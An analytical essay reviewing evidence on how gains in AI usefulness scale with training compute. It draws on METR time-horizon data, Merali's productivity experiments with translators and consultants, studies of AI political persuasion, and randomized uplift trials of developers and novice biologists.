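The figures in the third column are too high because they attribute gains from other improvements to compute. The fourth column accounts for better algorithms, but not for the extra inference compute that models now use on each task. Even so, every figure is several times larger than 0.05. At an elasticity of 0.59, ten times the effective compute makes the tasks AI can finish about four times as long.

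No one has trained models of many sizes with the same recipe to isolate the effect of training compute on time horizons. The cleanest measurement is for inference compute. AISI measured an elasticity of 0.65 on cybersecurity tasks by giving the same models a larger inference budget, so better algorithms cannot explain the result.

Part of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster pace to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning could no longer grow faster than total compute spending once it made up a sizable fraction of that total. METR's November figures showed no sign of a slowdown. If the explanation is right, however, the elasticity of 1.44 describes a period when developers were changing how they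 used compute, and it would be a poor guide to the effect of ten times more compute afterwards.

### Workers' judgments of everyday tasks

METR's tasks come mostly from computing. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much broader range of work, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The study kept tasks that involve text and that a language model might shorten by at least 10%. More than 40 models attempted them, and people with experience in the job made over 17,000 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the work as minimally sufficient without edits.

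In the second quarter of 2024, the best models reached that standard half the time on tasks that take people three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on tasks that take people a week. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this task length doubles every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because success in the workers' study barely depended on task length. At a success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate only to 52%. When the curve is this flat, a small improvement in the success rate greatly increases the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Mertens and colleagues give the same warning and prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year. The failure rate was falling at a pace that would halve it in 2.4 to 3.2 years, depending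 on task length.

The same data yield two very different estimates of the returns to compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year and accounted for all of the improvement, the elasticity of task length with respect to compute would be about 1.4, which is better than proportionate. The failure rate would fall with an exponent of only 0.13 to 0.18, so ten times the compute would remove between a quarter and a third of failures. The failure rate is more relevant to an employer who hands over a fixed set of tasks, because those tasks do not get longer when a model can handle longer ones. Task length matters more when length is the obstacle, as when a company wants to delegate a whole project.

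The 50% horizon also depends heavily on the quality required. In early 2024 it was roughly three hours for minimally sufficient work but only nine minutes for work of average quality. For superior work, models did not reach 50% success at any task length. These figures cover models only up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and later models would presumably do better. Mertens's team also put all the necessary information in the prompt, whereas people at work often have to find it.

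### Do errors really compound?

If tasks were chains of independent steps, success would fall steeply with length. A model that finished 60% of tasks of one length would finish only 0.6% (0.6^10) of tasks ten times as long. In Mertens's study, workers still accepted 52% of the AI's work at the longer length. METR's curves are steeper, but the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate for them still implies a success rate of about 34%.

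METR found similar evidence when it had GPT-5 attempt the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from independent slips, six attempts at a task with even odds of success would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. Most failures must therefore come from something in the particular task that the model cannot do, and reducing random slips would not prevent them.

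That undermines the derivation more than the trend. Horizons have grown exponentially whatever the mechanism, but the formula gives no reason to expect a particular exponent, or to expect that more compute will help most on long tasks. In the workers' study, larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, the opposite of what we would expect from compounding. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that combining many short steps into a long task may take additional training. This fits the idea that methods, not just size, have driven much of the growth in horizons.

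Assuming that a single mistake is fatal underestimates the length of the tasks a model can finish. People make errors throughout a long project and fix most of them. If a model catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from ε to ε(1 − r), and the feasible task length H grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Repairing 90% of errors therefore makes feasible tasks ten times longer with no gain in accuracy per step. If ε falls with compute C as C^−a, and the share of errors that escape repair falls as C^−b, then H grows as C^(a+b) rather than C^a. Errors are easiest to repair when the model gets clear feedback, such as a program crashing, whereas a flawed assumption in a business plan may go unnoticed for months.

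### Tasks that are easy to grade

Tasks with clear feedback are also easier to include in benchmarks and to use for reinforcement learning. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a computer, and acknowledges that they are much cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole. METR also bases its human times on people new to the project, so an eight-hour task may take an experienced employee far less time.

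The November update tried to cover work that calls for more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

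*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so some of the gap may come from the forecasting method.

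If real work always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 33, the elasticity would be the same for both, and with tenfold annual growth real work would reach the benchmark's current level in about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. This is only five months of data from one company, but if the pattern continues, the elasticities calculated from METR's trend will be too high for ordinary work. It may be hard to find out by how much, because Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

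## Experiments that give workers models of different sizes

Benchmark scores and time horizons describe what a model can do on its own. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, instead measured how much people benefit when the models they use are trained with more compute. After filing the plans in a public registry, Merali ran two experiments that are the most direct tests so far of whether usefulness keeps pace with compute. In each, Merali randomly assigned workers one of 13 language models or no AI, then compared the speed and quality of their work with the compute used to train their model.

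Randomly assigning models to workers rules out the possibility that better workers chose better models. But larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the gain that appears to come from compute may come from better data and training methods.

### Translators

For the 2024 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali hired 300 professional translators through the freelancing websites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The texts included a passage of fiction and a summary of research on drug prices. Everyone translated the first text without AI, as an individual baseline. Most then had a model's help with the other five, while a small control group continued without AI and took about ten minutes per text.

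Three experienced translators graded every translation out of 7. The workers earned $10 for the session and another $2 for each text with an average grade of at least 6. The graders earned more when their grades were close to the other graders', which gave them a reason to be careful.

With each tenfold increase in training compute, the time per text fell by 12.3% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 20%) and the grade rose by 0.25 points. Earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by 16.1%. Merali's 12.3% is an average saving of 51 seconds on texts that took AI users about seven minutes. The saving is about 9% in a second analysis in the same paper, which uses the logarithm of time and so gives less weight to a few very slow translations.

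Less skilled translators gained more. Merali split the group by how long people took on the first text. A tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% and the faster half's by 4.9%. These percentages exaggerate the gap because both divide the time saved, 90 and 21 seconds, by the overall average. The regression implies that the slower half took roughly ten minutes per text and the faster half four, so they saved about 15% and 9% of their own times. Speed on one text is also a crude measure of skill, since a fast translator may just be careless.

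### Consultants, data analysts and managers

Merali's second experiment, in the 2025 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, covered a wider range of work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part after passing a screening test that about 90% of applicants failed. Most came from the research platform Prolific. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Each profession had three possible tasks, which took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to use two long International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's report on investing in Greece, then email the analyst feedback.

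Acceptable work earned $15. Workers received another $15 if an experienced member of their profession graded the result 5 or higher out of 7.

Each year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less, but this estimate is very imprecise (p ≈ 0.31), with a 95% interval from a 16% fall in task time to a 6% rise. One reason is the small sample of 316 completed tasks, compared with 1,392 for the translators. The results also differed by profession, with time per task falling by about 9% per tenfold increase for both analysts and managers but rising by 6% for consultants. None of these three figures is statistically distinguishable from zero.

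The imprecise estimate is the one Merali originally set out to obtain. The May 2025 registration for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* lists the relationship between productivity and compute as the main analysis. The plan was for 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, and for 16 models. The published experiment has about twice as many people but only three of the five professions, so it does not show how much faster programmers, who are among the heaviest users of AI, would work with larger models.

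Merali reports that access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, but this figure is an unreliable guide to speed. The $0.69 is the baseline in a regression that adjusts for profession and task. Measured against the control group's actual average of $0.98, the gain is roughly 50%. The average time per task fell by only about 6%, too little to distinguish from no change. Earnings per minute can rise much more than time falls because people who finish very quickly have a large effect on average earnings per minute and little effect on average time.

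### How much compute would halve the time a task takes

Suppose that only compute improves. At the slope from the second experiment, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task time by about 0.941. Halving task time would then take about 11.4 tenfold increases, or about 250 billion times as much compute. The table shows the same calculation for other slopes, using Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year.

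| Slope | Cut in time per tenfold compute | Tenfold increases to halve the time | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, main estimate | 12.3% | 5.3 | 8 |
| Translators, logarithm of time | 8.9% | 7.4 | 11 |
| Consultants, analysts and managers | 5.9% | 11.4 | 16 |
| The same, most favourable end of the 95% interval | 16.2% | 3.9 | 6 |

At the least favourable end of that interval, more compute makes people slower and the time never halves.

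The elasticity of work done per hour is about 0.06 for the translators, roughly twice the 0.03 given earlier for the other professionals. The most favourable row gives 0.08, so returns are far from proportionate on this measure, whichever estimate is closest to the truth. If better methods also continue to contribute, task time would keep falling by 8% a year and halve in a little over eight years. Merali extends this trend to productivity in the whole US economy, which requires several further assumptions.

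These extrapolations assume that the line stays straight for another five or eleven orders of magnitude of compute. The translators' models spanned just over two, and no experiment has tested the assumption. The line could flatten, because people need some time to read the instructions and check the result however good the model is. It could also drop suddenly if the model became reliable enough to do the whole task unsupervised.

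Another limitation is that every worker did a short task of fixed length, which probably makes returns look lower than they are. A 26-minute assignment can't show whether a model can handle a week-long project. The experiments measure how much faster people do the work they already do, but they miss the value of work that people would hand over only to a better model.

### Compute or better methods?

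Merali also estimated how much of the annual progress came from compute. The trend by release date gives a total saving of 8.3% a year. Compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which accounts for 4.8 percentage points at the slope measured in the experiment. Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 points to better algorithms, a category that here includes users learning to work with AI. The abstract gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithms, but the rounded point figures give 58% and 42%, which also appear later in the paper.

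This method probably overstates the effect of compute. Merali estimated that effect without holding release date constant, so the compute figure includes some of the benefit of newer methods. If compute had no effect but grew exactly sixfold with every year of better algorithms, the regression would still show task time falling steadily as compute rose, and Merali's subtraction would leave no improvement to attribute to algorithms. Compute and release date were less closely linked among the real models, since developers also release small new models, but the error goes in the same direction.

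A second problem probably has the opposite effect. The annual trend includes the workers without AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Some of the 8.3% may therefore reflect the benefit of having any AI, rather than progress between models. The compute estimate excludes these workers, so subtracting it from the annual trend attributes any such benefit to algorithms.

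The noise matters more than either bias. The 95% interval for the compute estimate is wide enough that compute could have contributed none of the annual gain or all of it. The 56/44 split is a reasonable guess, but the experiment provides almost no evidence for it over a split like 30/70. A better test would compare models of several sizes from the same developer and generation, as in the earlier comparison of Llama models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

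### Tasks that need tools

Merali separated tasks that are mostly analysis and writing from what the paper calls agentic tasks, which require several steps with outside tools. Examples of agentic tasks include building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting data from PDFs of more than 100 pages and running statistical tests on the data. AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and by $0.34 on the agentic tasks, and the latter gain is not distinguishable from zero.

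The interface may explain much of this. Workers used the models through a text chat with limited access to tools, so a model could describe a spreadsheet but could not build one. Workers had to do the clicking, copying and formatting. Current agents can open files, run code and edit documents directly, so the experiment is little evidence of how useful they would be for the same tasks.

Merali also reports that newer models cut the time for tool-based work by 4.8% a year, compared with 10.7% for analytical work. The evidence for that difference is weak, because the rates become 9.6% and 10.5% after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and familiarity with AI. When progress is measured by compute, the difference is slightly reversed, with time falling by 6.5% per tenfold increase on tool-based tasks and by 5.4% on the others, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The chatbots were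 less useful for tasks that needed tools, but it isn't clear that their usefulness for those tasks grew more slowly.

### Why better models did not raise workers' grades

For the analytical tasks, Merali also collected 109 answers that 11 models had written alone, and had experts grade them for quality by the same standard. These grades rose by 0.51 points out of 7 with each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models averaged more than 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5.

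People who worked with a model averaged about 4.3 however good the model was, and their grades changed by only −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute. They improved on the answers of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, but made the answers of the strongest models, which scored 5 to 6, worse. By Merali's regression, people go from improving the answers to making them worse at about 5 × 10^24 calculations of training compute, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, though this figure is very approximate because the data are noisy.

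Merali suggests that people can improve work only if it is not much better than their own, and that they pull better work back toward their own level. Someone who can't tell a grade-6 report from a grade-4 report may rewrite the best parts of the grade-6 one. Merali also suggests that users settle for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the model. Deliberate settling is hard to explain under the pay scheme, because the bonus required a grade of 5 and many workers with the strongest models could have doubled their pay by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. It seems more likely that they did not know how good the answer was.

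That would fit the theoretical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026). In the model, a person and an AI together do better as the AI grows, provided the person judges its ability correctly. If people underrate the AI, joint performance improves much more slowly. If they overrate it, a larger AI can make the joint result worse. Merali's flat line looks most like underrating. But Qi and Wang derive these outcomes from assumptions about behaviour, and Merali did not measure what workers believed about their models, so the match is only suggestive.

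There are also less interesting explanations. Workers may have given the model only part of the instructions, whereas the AI-only answers came from the whole task. Expert graders may also favor long, polished text, which models produce easily and people tend to cut. If so, some of the quality that workers removed would have been worth little to an employer.

The data are also noisy. The flat line is estimated from 167 answers, or about 13 per model, so one or two unusual models could change its slope. The 95% interval for that slope is −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold increase, compared with 0.21 to 0.82 for the models alone. The slopes differ by about 0.54 points, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0. It is therefore fairly likely that people captured less than the full improvement in the models, but much less certain that they captured none of it. Grades for analytical tasks rose by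 0.38 points a year with the models' release dates, but that calculation again counts workers without AI as the earliest group, so it may only show that having AI helps.

The translators' results are the best reason to doubt that human involvement always caps quality. Their grades rose by 0.25 points per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 0.19 to 0.31), even though a person submitted every text. Professional translators may be better at recognising a good translation than consultants are at recognising a good strategy memo. The earlier models may also have been closer to the translators' level, so there were fewer good answers for the translators to make worse. If the first explanation is right, the cap depends on how easily people in each job can judge the AI's work, and training or better checking tools could raise it.

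In jobs where the cap does apply, buying a better model for staff would improve the quality of their work only a little, but the company might gain a lot by letting the model do some tasks alone. The return on the same training compute would then depend on how the company organised the work.

### Persuasion as a second outcome

Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and several colleagues have instead measured how model size affects an AI's ability to shift people's political opinions. Persuasion is useful to a campaign or a fundraiser, though not necessarily to the people persuaded. It has a clear unit, the change in how strongly people agree with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100.

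Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write short messages on ten US political issues. Nearly 26,000 American adults took part, and those in the AI group each read one message. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points, but the largest models were barely more persuasive than some with 7 to 13 billion.

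Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that argued for the intended side. After the researchers accounted for this, model size no longer had a clear effect. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected further scaling to add little.

That ceiling applied to single messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study of 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues let people talk with the models. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than a message written by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted it 52% more. Having people converse with the AI therefore made it more persuasive without any change to the model's training.

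Across 17 models spanning more than four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase in compute raised the models' effect on opinion by 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The leading models moved opinion by about 10.6 points, so ten times the compute would make them about 15% more persuasive. The returns are logarithmic, and the elasticity at that level is about 0.065, close to the figure for translators' speed.

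This study comes closer than Merali's to isolating the effect of compute, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of openly available models the same final training for conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, whose developers each use their own final training, it added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The consultants, analysts and managers in Merali's experiment also used models from different developers, which may be one reason its slope for compute is so uncertain.

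The final stage of training could matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably built with similar amounts of compute, differed by 3.5 points. By the study's trend, that is more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. In another test, a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models, about as much as using 29 times the training compute, but it required more inference compute. It added much less to commercial models. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg notes that such methods can make very small models as persuasive as very large commercial ones.

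A later experiment casts doubt on whether these opinion scores predict behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. In the second of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first study, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed attitudes and how many signatures it won. Giving people facts was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures. The gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute may therefore not apply to votes or donations, and no one has yet directly measured how those scale with compute.

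Recent models are nevertheless more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested them against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could earn cash prizes. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Much of its advantage came from the volume of text it produced. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A capable model's value can thus depend heavily on how much output the setting allows, which training compute alone does not determine.

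When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that needs opinions to last until an election would therefore get far less from the model than scores taken right after a conversation suggest.

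## Trials that compare people working with and without AI

Merali's experiments mainly compared people using weaker models with people using stronger ones. An uplift trial measures how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Researchers randomly allow AI for some people or tasks, forbid it for the rest, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, borrowing from fields with a longer history of experiments, such as medicine and economics.

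When the outcome is time, the usual measure is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If S is −50%, tasks take half as long and people work twice as fast. If S is +19%, tasks take 19% longer.

As Luca Righetti writes for METR (2026), a trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it, so its result can easily disagree with a benchmark score. Suppose a worker tries AI first and does the task by hand if the result is unusable. Let T be the time the task takes by hand, c the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, and p the chance that the result is usable. The average time with AI is then

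c + (1 − p)T

A person who tries AI first and does the task by hand if it fails saves time on average only if AI's chance of success is greater than the time spent trying it divided by the time the task takes by hand. For example, a model with a benchmark score of 40% might succeed on a task 40% of the time and take an hour to try. A newcomer who would need eight hours by hand would average 5.8 hours with AI, a saving of about 28%. An expert who would need two hours by hand would average 2.2 hours with the same model, a loss of 10%.

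### Experienced programmers in their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with people much like that expert. The participants were 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged about ten years old and more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

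Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the developers defined their tasks before the flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into several. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours per task. They were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

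| Estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 with it, and they believed afterwards that it had taken about 80.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is strong evidence against the 20% saving they thought they had made. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.)

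### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five. One was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers read every line the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to use AI to solve a problem before deleting the result and writing the code by hand.

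The slowdown was also larger on tasks that developers knew well, and one developer said that an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. The same group found AI useful for unfamiliar work. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change, estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

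Two further explanations were the size of the projects and their maintainers' unwritten knowledge. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. The people on the project knew this, but the model lacked that information, and such details were hard to explain in a prompt.

The remaining explanation was overconfidence. Nobody had to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Developers probably kept using it because they thought it was helping. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, a real benefit that completion times don't reflect.

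The researchers found evidence against several simpler explanations, including an unfamiliar code editor, outdated models and cheating. They also saw no clear improvement during a developer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. It is less certain whether developers did more work when they used AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code with it, relative to the task's forecast length, but the difference was not statistically significant, and longer code is not necessarily better. All these comparisons split a small trial into even smaller groups, so they can suggest causes but are less able to establish them.

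### The follow-up trial

During 2025, developers began using agents such as Claude Code that can work on a task by themselves. METR started a second trial that August and published the results in February 2026. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Neither result is distinguishable from no change.

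The returning developers' results allow a rough comparison over time. If they worked equally fast without AI in both trials, the shift from +19% to −18% means they became about 1.45 times as fast with AI in roughly half a year. Training compute grows about 2.2-fold in that time. If compute caused the whole improvement, the elasticity would be nearly 0.5, far above the 0.03 to 0.06 from Merali's experiments. But the two intervals together are consistent with elasticities from less than 0.1 to almost 0.9, and only ten of the 16 original developers came back. The switch to agents also changed how people used the models, so much of the gain may have come from better tools rather than more compute.

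METR considers even the basic estimates unreliable, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, which is hardest to accept for those who expect the most from it. More developers refused to take part than before, though some may have done so mainly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

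Developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Such omissions can make the measured saving much too low. For example, if AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks but would have saved 50% on the fifth of tasks that developers withheld, the true average saving is about 13%, assuming all the tasks take equally long by hand.

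More data went missing after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks made working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might start an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. Recording the full hour would hide most of the gain, while recording only the 20 minutes would ignore the wait. Several developers told METR that they had trouble reporting their time in such cases.

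The missing people and tasks probably make AI look less useful than it was, so METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the overall saving to 20%. Assuming that half were missing is generous, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of each. But the true saving could still be above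 20%, because the missing tasks may have been unlike any in the data, such as a task that takes two hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 90%.

Trials can avoid these refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for further training an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The difference is large, but the pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI. The task was also easy for a computer to score, like most of METR's benchmark tasks.

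### Felt speed and measured speed

The first trial's most lasting lesson may be that skilled people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

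Respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among different people. METR's own staff, many of whom knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

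Gains in speed and value can differ even if nobody misjudges anything, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) analyses how the size of the gain depends on which tasks researchers count. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours on a report. With AI, the report takes six hours, and the analyst uses the other two to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 16 hours by hand. The analyst is 1.33 times as fast if we count only the report, but three times as fast if we also count the dashboard, because 24 hours' worth of work now takes eight. If the dashboard is worth no more than two extra hours of AI-assisted report writing, though, the gain in value is only 1.33-fold.

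Records of people's work avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they can still overstate the gain from AI. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven staff members in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity because people use agents where they expect them to help, some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand, and the model tended to give longer estimates than the staff did.

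The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others usually ran little more than one. This suggests trials of one task at a time miss part of what agents can do. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, so the value of running several agents is uncertain.

### Earlier trials in the workplace

Most of the earlier workplace studies found gains, although they tested models now several generations old. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

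In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks well suited to GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it. On another task, chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

Becker and colleagues list several earlier studies of programming. Sida Peng and colleagues reported a 56% speedup in 2023, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is self-contained and probably similar to many examples in a model's training data. Elise Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speedup in a 2024 trial at a company, also on a task the researchers had set.

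Other trials followed programmers in their ordinary jobs. In 2024, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues found a 55% increase in output, and Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase across three field experiments published in 2025. These trials are more realistic, but they measure output by things like lines of code and proposed changes to a program. AI can raise such counts by writing longer code or making it easier to submit work in smaller pieces. METR's first trial avoided this problem by setting the tasks in advance. The positive results do not directly contradict it because they concern different outcomes, and often less experienced people or simpler code.

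### Novices in a biology laboratory

In many offices AI helped beginners most, so it might help people with almost no experience even more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks with minimal guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

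Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the procedures, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

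Test scores had given reason to expect a much larger benefit. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Both forecasts were far too high, but the forecasters may have been right about the relative benefit. So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

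Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The most reasonable interpretation is that AI probably helped a little, and that a very large benefit is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

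How people used the models may explain some of the shortfall. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped the AI identify what had gone wrong. But those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. METR suggests that trials may underestimate a model if people need months to learn how to use it or if other companies have yet to build tools around it. Trials also become outdated quickly. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was under way.

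### What makes uplift large or small

Skill affects how much time AI can save a person and how well they can judge its work. Beginners have more time to save, which helps explain the results in customer support. But a complete novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models with strong test scores did not help people more in the laboratory. The largest gains may therefore go to people who would be slow to do the work themselves but can quickly tell whether it is right. No trial has tested this directly. In the biology trial, the benefit of AI did not clearly depend on how much biology people already knew, though nearly everyone was close to the bottom of the knowledge scale.

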